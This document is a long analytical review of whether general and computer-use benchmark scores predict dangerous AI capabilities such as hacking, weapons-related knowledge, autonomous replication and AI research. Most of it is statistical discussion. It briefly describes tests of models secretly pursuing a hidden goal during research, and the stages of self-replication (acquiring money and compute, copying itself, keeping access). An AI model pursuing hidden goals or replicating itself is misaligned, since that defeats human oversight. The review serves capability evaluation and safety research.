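Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether tests of practical work measure something that other benchmarks don't. The data came from a leaderboard whose operator runs every model in the same way, and covered 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks involved practical work: professional assignments (GDPval), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and two sets of customer-service jobs that require tools. None of the four used a graphical desktop, so the study is evidence only about computer use in the broad sense.

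The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis did not support a second factor. The practical tests did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four practical tests loaded mainly on the same one, with GDPval at 0.84 and Terminal-Bench at 1.01. However, that factor correlated closely with another, so the grouping looks like a subdivision of general capability.

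Zhu then predicted each practical benchmark from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but clear with simple linear methods, which predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees the average did better. The three factors also predicted most of the non-practical benchmarks better than the average did, so the average leaves out information about those benchmarks too. Still, a general average is good enough for a rough estimate of how well a model will do at the command line.

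### How much is just newer and bigger models

To check whether release dates alone created the general factor, Zhu removed the trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate of this change is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

Krakauer did the same with an older and smaller set. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, for which 19 models had complete scores, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, or 77% with the time trend removed. Another way to hold the date roughly constant is to group models released within a few months of one another. On four of the benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for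 later models.

Krakauer reads the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, as developers adopt different designs and add tools and long chains of reasoning. That may be right, but the last figure comes from four models, and parallel analysis did not support a second component in any set large enough to test. Krakauer also reports that once the general component is removed, most pairs of tests correlate negatively, as if skill in one came at the expense of another. Most of this effect is an arithmetic consequence of removing the component. When five tests have nearly equal weights on it, what remains of their scores has to cancel out, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

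The other possible explanation for the general factor is model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied open models on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and argued that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for a model's number of parameters. According to Zhu's summary, a plain factor analysis of these scores gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance, and correcting each score for model size lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. With a large number of tests, the formula above makes the first component's share roughly equal to the average correlation. Size therefore explains a good part of the general factor in these data, but much of the factor remains after the correction.

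Kearns proposed a different model, in which size influences several capabilities and these influence the scores, with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor, fitted the data more parsimoniously than ordinary factor analysis, and predicted scores on held-out subtasks better than Ruan and colleagues' method. Neither the puzzles Kearns used nor the five benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis require computer use.

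These corrections can also remove information that forecasters want, since newer and bigger models really are more capable. With the trend removed, the data show only whether a model that is unusually good at one thing for its age or size is also unusually good at others. That would have to be true for someone to spot an unexpectedly dangerous model from its computer-use scores.

### Four abilities instead of one

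Ability can also be modelled as something between a single general factor and a separate ability for every test. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures on more than 4,000 open models from a public leaderboard of text benchmarks. The best overall combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. It reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better than a single factor did. It also separated right from wrong answers better on data held back from the fitting, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 for the single factor, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95 but reproduced the correlations worst of all.

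In August 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's index from one ability to four. In their model, each benchmark has a loading on every ability, and the expected score is

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

where the θs are the test-taker's four abilities, the *a*s are the benchmark's loadings, *d* is its difficulty and *c* is the score that guessing would earn. The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

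| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Questions on chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, including freelance projects and software engineering |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and general-knowledge tests |

The benchmarks that define the scientific axis include the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. If the four-axis model is right to separate agentic capability from scientific knowledge, a test of long office tasks and a test of weapons-related knowledge measure different things, and an AI system could improve on one without improving as much on the other.

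The fit should be treated with caution. Only 6% of the table had scores, an average of about six per test-taker, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes, so the researchers had to add two assumptions. They required human experts to be at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and they favored solutions in which each new release in a model family was better than the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small AI models differently, mainly on the agentic axis, though the positions of the leading models stayed the same.

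A statistical model with four axes predicts scores left out of the fitting better than a model with one axis, by about 1,000 units, give or take 33, on a standard measure. Some of that advantage probably arises because the data include people as well as AI models. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can fit both. Data on AI models alone might need fewer axes.

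The formula also adds the abilities together, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The toy calculation for an attack multiplied general and specialist skill, so neither could replace the other. The researchers tried a version that multiplies the abilities, but the fitting procedure did not converge, which is more a sign of sparse data than evidence about how attacks work.

### Deep or contingent

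Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve performance by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

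AI history has examples of both narrow and general capability. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks that nobody had specifically trained them for. Epoch AI took its second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

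The two explanations make different predictions about dangerous abilities. In a deep world, a model that gets better at spreadsheets and server repairs also gets better at writing exploits, whether or not its developer wants it to. Evaluators could then use ordinary scores to anticipate even dangerous abilities that nobody had worked on. In a contingent world, the general factor covers only the abilities that developers chose to develop. Finding software flaws might well improve with the rest because it is commercially valuable, but help with making a pathogen might not, since it has no legitimate market.

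Ordinary benchmark tables look much the same whether or not the general factor reflects a deep underlying ability, so more correlations of the usual kind will not settle the question. Epoch AI suggests testing an unusual capability that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores follow the general factor, as they should if the factor is deep. This is hard in practice because outsiders do not know what a model saw in training and so cannot tell what is unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tests.

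The corrections for date and size help only a little. Much of the general factor remains after them, which counts against the idea that it only reflects models improving over time. But even if abilities rose together only because developers worked on all of them, a developer with more money and better staff would still do more work on every ability than its rivals did in the same month, and its models would be better at everything for their age.

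Differences between developers are more informative. If the contingent explanation is right, models from the same developer should share strengths and weaknesses that reflect its priorities, and Epoch AI found this pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got a less clear result. When they predicted a model's scores without using the same developer's other models, accuracy fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

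An experiment would be more convincing than any of these comparisons. A researcher could train a model further on only ordinary computer tasks and measure whether its hacking or biology scores also rose. The reverse experiment, removing one kind of knowledge and measuring the rest, would test whether a model can lose one ability and keep the others. Training on one skill may also help closely related skills but do little for distant ones, in which case computer-use scores could help predict hacking scores but be nearly useless for predicting biology scores.

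### How far to trust the tables

Most cells in these tables are empty, and the analysts filled them using assumptions. Epoch AI replaced each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled theirs by assuming that two dimensions were enough, then interpreted those two dimensions. When they checked the first dimension against only the reported scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with it. But the parts of their table with no gaps were very small, such as 42 models on four benchmarks or six models on thirteen. Epoch AI's second component was of borderline significance, and much of it could result from how the gaps were filled.

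The models are not independent either. Many of the 4,000 entries that Hardy and colleagues studied were modified copies or blends of a few originals, which makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the results towards the most popular families. The effect on the general factor can be large. When Zhu kept one row for each underlying model instead of one for each reasoning setting, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

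Developers influence which benchmarks these studies include. They advertise results on tests that matter to customers, other developers report the same tests for comparison, and researchers drop tests that too few models have taken. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are economically valuable and widely used, and it limits cherry-picking by running some tests itself. Agent tests are especially likely to be dropped because they are expensive to run. Zhu had to leave out one, APEX-Agents, because it had too few scores. Tests of dangerous capabilities are rarer still. Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. A general factor estimated from the benchmarks developers advertise may therefore not extend to dangerous capabilities, which they would rather not advertise.

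Finally, the result depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* warns that a benchmark with scores from 2019 to 2025 will correlate highly with almost any other benchmark covering the same years, because nearly any test can distinguish a 2019 model from a 2025 one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, shows that a component can be fragile when the set of models is small. Its first component accounted for 48.7% of the variance, but the pattern changed when Meta's models were excluded. With rankings instead of raw scores, the share fell to 40.8% and parallel analysis supported no factors.

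### Nobody has analysed simple agency tasks alone

No one has directly tested the claim that spreadsheet, web-form and server-repair tasks all measure one dimension. No published study appears to have run a factor analysis on simple agency tasks alone. Zhu's four practical benchmarks come closest, but they include demanding professional work and leave out graphical desktop tasks. The agentic axis of the four-axis model is based mostly on long, difficult projects. The audit of agent-safety benchmarks measured how agents behave when someone tries to misuse or mislead them, rather than how well they can work.

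OSWorld's pass-or-fail results for many agents provide most of the data needed for such a study. A researcher could treat each task as a separate question, as Hardy and colleagues did with text benchmarks, and test whether one general factor is enough or whether reading the screen, writing code and keeping track of a long job need separate factors. The main obstacle would be a shortage of sufficiently different models, since results from a few dozen related agents cannot support a complicated factor structure, however many tasks the agents attempt.

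The little evidence available suggests that one dimension is not quite enough to explain models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same as three other models on OSWorld-Verified but far higher than they did on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. If a single ability determined both scores and the test conditions were comparable, models with such similar scores on the first test should not differ so much on the second.

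## General scores compared with dangerous-capability scores

The general factor in ordinary benchmarks helps to predict danger only if dangerous capabilities depend on it too. Few researchers have tested this directly by giving the same models an ordinary test and a dangerous-capability test and comparing the results. The existing comparisons mostly concern hacking and exam-style questions about biology and chemistry. According to *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, most existing evaluations cover a single capability or one developer's models, and nobody can combine the separate results into one profile.

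### How much correlation to expect anyway

Correlations between ordinary benchmarks give a baseline. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests rank the models, among 15 benchmarks. Each pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A correlation of 0.7 between a hacking test and an office-task test would therefore be typical.

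Some of these correlations rest on very little data. If two tests ranked five models at random, the rankings would still correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Release dates also inflate the correlations between tests that span several years. A partial correlation shows how much of a relation is left once a third quantity, here the release date, is held constant:

r(XY, given T) = (r(XY) − r(XT) × r(YT)) / √((1 − r(XT)²) × (1 − r(YT)²))

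Suppose that an office-task test and a hacking test correlate at 0.85, and that each correlates at 0.9 with the models' release dates. The partial correlation between the two tests, controlling for release date, is (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.21. Among models of the same age, the office score would account for only about 4% of the variation in hacking scores. Small changes in the raw correlation change this result a lot. If the raw correlation were 0.95, the partial correlation would be 0.74, and if it were 0.80, the partial correlation would be slightly below zero.

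The 0.85 figure is high enough to roughly forecast the dangerous capabilities of next year's models, as long as both skills keep rising together. The 0.21 figure is the relevant one for identifying an unusually dangerous model among this month's releases.

### Hacking through a graphical screen

Only one published study appears to set OSWorld scores beside scores on a dangerous capability. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HackWorld*, collected 36 web applications with deliberate security flaws, mostly from past hacking competitions. The agent works in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. It sees screenshots, clicks and types as it would in OSWorld, and passes if it breaks into the application and submits a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Seven models have scores on both tests:

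| Model | OSWorld | HackWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 38.1% | 0% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | 27.3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0% | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.06. Ren, Jiang and colleagues conclude that general computer-use skill does not carry over to hacking in any simple way. They may be right, but the table is weak evidence because five of the seven models solved no hacking challenges and the other two solved five between them. Two closely related tests can look unrelated if one is too hard for nearly every model. The study also gives two different figures for Claude 4 Opus, 5.6% in one table and 0% in another, for what seems to be the same set-up.

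Claude 4 Sonnet had the best OSWorld score but solved nothing, even when the researchers gave it extra descriptions of the screen. It opened a security tool in only 44% of its attempts, compared with 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This could mean that it gave up early, declined to attack, or did not know how. Epoch AI's general index explains the result no better than OSWorld does, because it places Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than a point apart.

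The agents failed at planning and at recovering from errors, and their failures had little to do with reading the screen. They stalled at routine errors such as a missing page, ran one scanner after another without using the results, or repeated the same useless action. These skills count as part of general agency in the argument from what an attack requires, but OSWorld's short tasks hardly test them. A comparison using OSWorld 2.0 would be better, but nobody appears to have published one. All seven models are also old, and today's leading models score about twice as high on OSWorld as the best of the seven.

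### The Cyber-ECI and the Mythos jump

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) makes a much larger comparison, using general capability instead of OSWorld. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single scale, the Cyber-ECI. Most of them measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They include capture-the-flag exercises like those in HackWorld, simulated company networks that an agent has to take over step by step, and a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) that thieves had robbed. One benchmark, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, tests defence.

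To build the index, Epoch AI first fits its usual curve to general and cyber benchmarks together. It then holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from the cyber benchmarks alone. A model with a cyber score of 160 and a general score of 155 hacks as well as expected for a model with a general score of 160.

Epoch AI scales its domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber-ECI cannot show whether hacking ability has improved faster than other abilities over several years. It can still show a sudden jump by one model. The method's first step also assumes that a single ability governs both kinds of test, so any later agreement between the two indexes is weaker evidence than it looks.

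Claude Mythos Preview made such a jump. Epoch AI estimated that it was 7 months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

*How good is Mythos?* questioned whether Mythos Preview was a leap, since the model was almost exactly on trend on CTI-REALM and only slightly ahead on CyberGym, where models have to crash programs that contain known flaws. Epoch AI's explanation is that some testers had an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that several of the older benchmarks were nearly saturated. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was clearly ahead on newer tests such as ExploitBench. Epoch AI's explanation seems right for exploit writing. CTI-REALM measures a different skill, so its results are only weak evidence against it.

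### Did the general score jump as well?

General scores would not reveal a jump in hacking ability in advance if general capability stayed on trend. GPT-5.5 is a mild example, because it was three months ahead of the cyber trend but slightly behind the general one. Epoch AI gives it a general score of 158.7, which is 1.5 points below the trend for its release date. The trend rises 14 points a year, so the model was about five weeks behind. The uncertainty is large enough that its positions relative to the two trends could be nearly the same. The general trend is also a demanding standard because it is based only on models that set a record on release.

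Mythos Preview is harder to compare because it has no score in Epoch AI's public general data. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which uses both internal and public benchmarks. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend that rises 13.6 points a year, or about five months of progress. The corresponding figure for cyber is seven months, with an interval of 3 to 13 months, so the comparison gives no evidence that general and cyber capabilities diverged.

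Anthropic chose those benchmarks, so an outside check is useful. Claude Fable 5, an imperfect stand-in for Mythos Preview, came out in June on the same day as Mythos Preview's successor. Epoch AI gives it a general score of 162.5. A model with that score in early April would have been about two and a half months ahead of the general trend, though the uncertainty in the score allows for anything from roughly on trend to five months ahead. On this estimate, the general score probably jumped too, but by less than the cyber score. *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the release, reported no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size and the time that had passed.

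Even if the two scores moved together, the general score would have been a poor guide to what the jump meant in practice. CyScenarioBench requires an agent to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, with general scores of about 153, never succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8, at about 158, succeeded in 16.6% of runs, and Mythos Preview in 29.2%. The five-point rise in the general index looked much like the five points before it and gave no sign that complete attacks had become possible somewhere along it.

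The relation between general and cyber scores may also be changing. Around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that Claude's skill at hacking exercises had until then been a by-product of building generally useful assistants. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic deliberately worked on cyber skills to help defenders. When a developer does this, its models' cyber scores can rise faster than one would expect from their general scores.

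Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude do better at software than their general scores imply. A software score might therefore predict a Claude model's hacking ability better than a general score does, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

Finding software flaws is a separate skill from exploiting them, and it has no useful benchmark score to compare with general scores. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that the best models had not saturated, so it counted reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations instead. The count exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used and heavily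 checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. If that is right, a low general score is weak evidence that a model lacks this skill.

### Knowledge of biology and chemistry

The best-known figures for biology and chemistry come from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether benchmarks that developers advertise as safety tests measure safety. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They computed a general score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of 12 benchmarks, then correlated these scores with results on dozens of safety tests.

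One of these was WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons. The researchers scored it upside down, so that a model got a higher mark for knowing less, and all the correlations came out strongly negative. With the sign reversed, they are:

| Part of WMDP | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
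| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The first component, which serves as the general score, accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the ordinary benchmarks, so a typical benchmark correlated with it at about 0.84. In 2024, WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, fit the general score about as well as the 12 benchmarks used to compute it. This is less surprising given that those benchmarks were also question-and-answer tests, including one made of medical exam questions. None of them involved operating a computer.

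The last column raises the same problem as release dates. General scores and training compute had a correlation of 0.965 among the base models in the study and a similarly strong one among the chat models. If the correlation for the chat models was also about 0.965, the formula above gives partial correlations of −0.04 for biology, 0.07 for chemistry and 0.24 for cybersecurity. If it was 0.90, they are 0.31, 0.26 and 0.39. In both cases, a model's general score added little information about its hazardous knowledge beyond what its training compute already provided.

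At that time, developers mostly improved models by making them bigger. The four-axis version of Epoch AI's index, which covers newer models, separates this kind of knowledge from skill at long tasks.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports results for 18 models on about a dozen general benchmarks and on tests of several dangers. The general benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and GAIA, in which an assistant has to look things up, open files and use tools. Of the general benchmarks, GAIA is the closest to ordinary computer work. GPQA Diamond and GAIA scores correlate at 0.79 across the 21 configurations in the lab's table, which lists some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

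That relation is strong, but it has large exceptions. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 69.7% on the GPQA science questions, but V3 solved 20.0% of the GAIA tasks and R1 solved 50.3%. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than QwQ-32b on GPQA but four times as high on GAIA. Estimates of scientific knowledge based on GAIA scores would therefore be badly wrong for some of these models. GPQA questions are not about weapons, so these results are only weak evidence of how scores on a test of hazardous knowledge would relate to GAIA scores.

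### Practical help in the laboratory

Answering multiple-choice questions correctly is quite different from helping a person make something. Troubleshooting tests are closer to that kind of help, because the model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. Shanghai AI Lab placed the models in the yellow, or early-warning, zone for knowledge of hazardous biology, but in the less serious green zone for troubleshooting protocols.

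The gap has since narrowed, at least in test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Models also improved greatly at ordinary tasks over the same period. The two trends could have a shared cause, but separate causes would explain them equally well.

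Trials with human beginners are the most realistic tests, but they are the least useful for this comparison. Each trial usually gives participants one model or a few from the same period, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation across models. No study appears to relate the benefit participants get in trials like the two CSIS describes to a model's general score, let alone its computer-use score.

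### Autonomous replication

Replication should be the danger most closely tied to computer skill, because every step of it is done on a computer. AISI's results suggest that the link is stronger for some stages than for others. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI tested the five best models on RepliBench. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and were weak at copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them. The early stages consist largely of signing up for services and paying for them, which is close to what an ordinary computer-use test contains. A good score on such a test may therefore predict success at the early stages better than success at replication as a whole. AISI adds that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not prove that a model could replicate.

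AISI also charts models' success on basic precursor skills, which it describes as upstream of hazardous capabilities, beside their success on simplified versions of self-replication and AI research. This is close to the comparison needed, but the chart arranges models by release date, so both scores could rise simply because newer models are better in general. The partial correlation was meant to correct for this. AISI would need to report whether models that are unusually good at the precursor skills for their release date are also unusually good at self-replication.

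Shanghai AI Lab also tested replication, putting most models in the green zone and some reasoning models in the yellow zone. Reasoning models also did well on many of the general benchmarks, which is consistent with a link between general skill and replication ability. But the zones are coarse, and all 18 models fell in the green zone for cyberattacks even though their GAIA scores ranged from 5% to 61%. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds 17 harder cyber scenarios, which should separate the models better.

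### AI research

For AI research, the nearest thing to a comparison is between Epoch AI's general index and METR's time horizon, which rests partly on AI-research tasks. Epoch AI noted that, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5 stands at 150 on the index and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the rule can be written as

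horizon ≈ 2.28 hours × 2^((C − 150) / 5)

where C is the model's general score. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, which gives about 10.6 hours. METR measured 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, so the rule did remarkably well over more than two doublings. But the agreement depends on choosing the strictest of METR's three counts, since the other two gave far longer horizons.

Some of the relation also arises because the general index is calculated partly from the scores it is compared with. Epoch AI says that its index uses every benchmark in its correlation study as an input, including METR's time horizon.

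No published study appears to correlate general or computer-use scores with RE-Bench scores across many models. Shanghai AI Lab's test of "uncontrolled AI R&D" can't substitute for such a study, because it measured behaviour, specifically whether models secretly pursue a different goal while doing research. A model could pass because it behaved well or because it was not capable enough to cheat.

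### Reaching OSWorld through the general index

Apart from HackWorld, which covers seven models, no published study appears to compare OSWorld scores with any dangerous capability. There are no such comparisons for biology, chemistry, replication or AI research. The link could instead be estimated indirectly, by comparing OSWorld scores with general capability and then general capability with dangerous capabilities.

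Scores on long computer-use tasks seem to follow general capability closely. For the seven models on both of Yutori's OSWorld lists, Epoch AI's general score correlates at 0.89 with OSWorld-Verified, which has shorter tasks, and at 0.97 with the partial score on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched three models on the short tasks but beat them on the long ones, and its higher general score accounts for much of that lead. However, seven models is a very small sample, and Epoch AI's score may itself include OSWorld results.

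OSWorld and hacking scores can each correlate with the general score without correlating strongly with each other. The formula for partial correlation sets limits on the correlation between them. If both correlate with the general score at 0.9, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. If both correlate with it at 0.7, which is about the median that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories, their correlation with each other could be slightly below zero. These limits hold only when all three scores come from the same models, but the WMDP figures come from chat models of 2024 and the OSWorld figures from agents of 2026. Even a correlation of 0.62 could be due entirely to release dates.

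## Experiments with small proxy tasks

Researchers can build proxy tests instead of relying on existing benchmark scores. A proxy test is a cheap test meant to predict the result of a more expensive or more dangerous one. If a few minutes of harmless puzzles could predict whether an agent can manage a job that takes days, evaluators could screen every new model, even a half-trained one, without letting it attempt an attack. The experiments so far deal almost entirely with software engineering. They test whether short tasks rank models in the same order as long ones, and whether success on short tasks predicts how often an agent will finish a long one. A proxy can rank models well but still predict their success rates badly.

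### Persistence, dexterity and adaptability

In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues started from the hypothesis that an agent needs certain basic abilities, which they call precursors, before it can work reliably on long tasks by itself. Their examples are persistence (carrying on with a task), dexterity (handling tools accurately) and adaptability (changing approach when circumstances change).

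A task that isolates a precursor should require that ability and little else. A persistence task should be easy at every step but tedious to finish, so that agents fail because they give up, not because they lack knowledge. Brown and colleagues used simple tasks that a program generates. These tasks take little effort to produce, and a model is unlikely to have seen the exact answers in training. They based one adaptability task on developmental psychology, a field that has long studied this ability in children. In one standard test, children sort cards by colour and then switch to sorting by shape.

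They wanted to predict scores on a long task, SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software projects. An agent receives a bug report and the project's code, and passes if hidden tests succeed after it edits the code. Scores on the adaptability task had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other proxies had correlations above 0.8. One proxy that takes an agent only about 10 steps also correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds of steps.

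Brown and colleagues then used the proxies to predict agents' SWE-bench scores. The predictions were correct but had large error bars. The researchers called the results preliminary and suggested testing more models on more generated tasks.

### What a correlation from eight models is worth

A correlation of 0.95 sounds almost perfect, but its value depends heavily on the number of models. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is to convert the correlation *r* to a quantity *z* whose errors roughly follow a normal curve:

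z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With *n* models, the 95% interval for *z* is about *z* ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), and its two ends are then converted back to correlations. If a study tested eight models and found a correlation of 0.95, *z* would be 1.83 and its interval would run from 0.96 to 2.71, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.99. The proxy could therefore account for between 55% and 98% of the variation in the long-task scores. A correlation of 0.74 would be unremarkable, since Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between ordinary benchmarks in the same category. With 20 models and the same observed correlation, the interval would narrow to between 0.88 and 0.98.

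Small samples also make individual predictions imprecise. If the eight SWE-bench scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% prediction interval for a ninth model of average ability would be about ±13 points, even if the observed correlation were 0.95.

Trying several proxies and reporting the best one inflates the result further. For example, ten proxies might each have a true correlation of 0.8 with the long task. In a study of eight models, the best of the ten would typically show a correlation of about 0.95 if their chance errors were independent. The inflation is smaller in practice because the same models take every test, so the errors partly overlap. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the proxy with one group of models and measuring its accuracy on another.

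### How PACE predicts agent scores

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, applied this safeguard. They wanted to predict scores on expensive agent benchmarks from a small set of cheap questions. Running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, costs about $600 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions came from 19 existing benchmarks with nearly 60,000 items in total, covering areas such as following instructions, planning, coding, logic and visual puzzles. The method has four steps:

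1. **Scoring.** Fourteen models answer the questions, and the researchers also collect their scores on the agent benchmark.
2. **Selection.** The program looks for questions on which the models' results follow the same order as their agent scores. It chooses some on this basis alone. It chooses others that also contribute a lot to the main patterns in the whole table of results. Together they make a set of 100.
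3. **Regression.** The program reduces each group of answers to a few dimensions, fits a weighted sum that predicts the agent score, and blends the two predictions. It also repeatedly resamples the agent benchmark's tasks, so that the fit allows for noise in the agent scores.
4. **Leave-one-out testing.** The researchers remove one model, repeat the selection and regression with the other 13, and predict the missing score. They do this for each of the 14 models in turn.

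Because the program selects questions afresh each time, a question cannot get into the set by happening to match the score it has to predict. The results were:

| Agent benchmark | Task | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research and tool use | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
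| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs from reports with images | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that expose bugs | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

Song and colleagues achieved this at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents. But SWE-bench Verified has both the smallest error and the weakest rank correlation, probably because the 14 models scored so close together that even guessing the average would have produced a small error. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.67 among 14 models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Without the resampling step, the correlation fell to 0.39.

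An average error under 4 points is good enough for choosing which models to test fully, but less adequate when a model is near a safety threshold. If the errors were normally distributed, about one prediction in twenty would be off by more than 9 points. On CyScenarioBench, an error that large would be over half the gap between Claude Opus 4.8's score and the scores of models that never completed an attack.

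The questions selected to predict SWE-bench Verified are also an odd match for it. The benchmark involves only text and code, but 65 of the 100 questions test understanding of images and only 7 test writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so those questions did little to distinguish between models. That makes sense statistically, but solving visual puzzles is hardly what enables a model to fix software, so the puzzles predict bug-fixing only as long as developers improve both skills together. Song and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors may grow for models unlike those in the study and recommend updating the questions periodically.

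PACE is only indirect evidence about computer-use tests, because its inputs are questions rather than multi-step agent tasks, and none of its four targets is a dangerous capability.

### Measuring agents before post-training

A proxy would be particularly useful early in development, because developers have to choose data and methods long before they can test the finished agent. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, notes that the usual signal, the model's error in predicting text, changes very predictably with computing power but is a flawed guide to performance on the tasks that matter.

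In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) run the full agent task on a pretrained model. Such a model does not reliably follow the format that an ordinary agent program requires, so they give it the first few steps of another agent's transcript and let it continue. These steps may show which files are relevant but not the solution. If the model tries to submit without editing anything, or keeps repeating an action, it gets one hint.

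They tested six open models, whose success rates on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 7.1% to 37.7% with one agent program. The models ranked much the same with a second program, but one model's score rose from 21.9% to 33.0%, so elicitation matters even at this stage. Another model solved 24.2% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but none in all eight. An agent this unreliable would be less worrying for self-replication than for attacks that can be retried.

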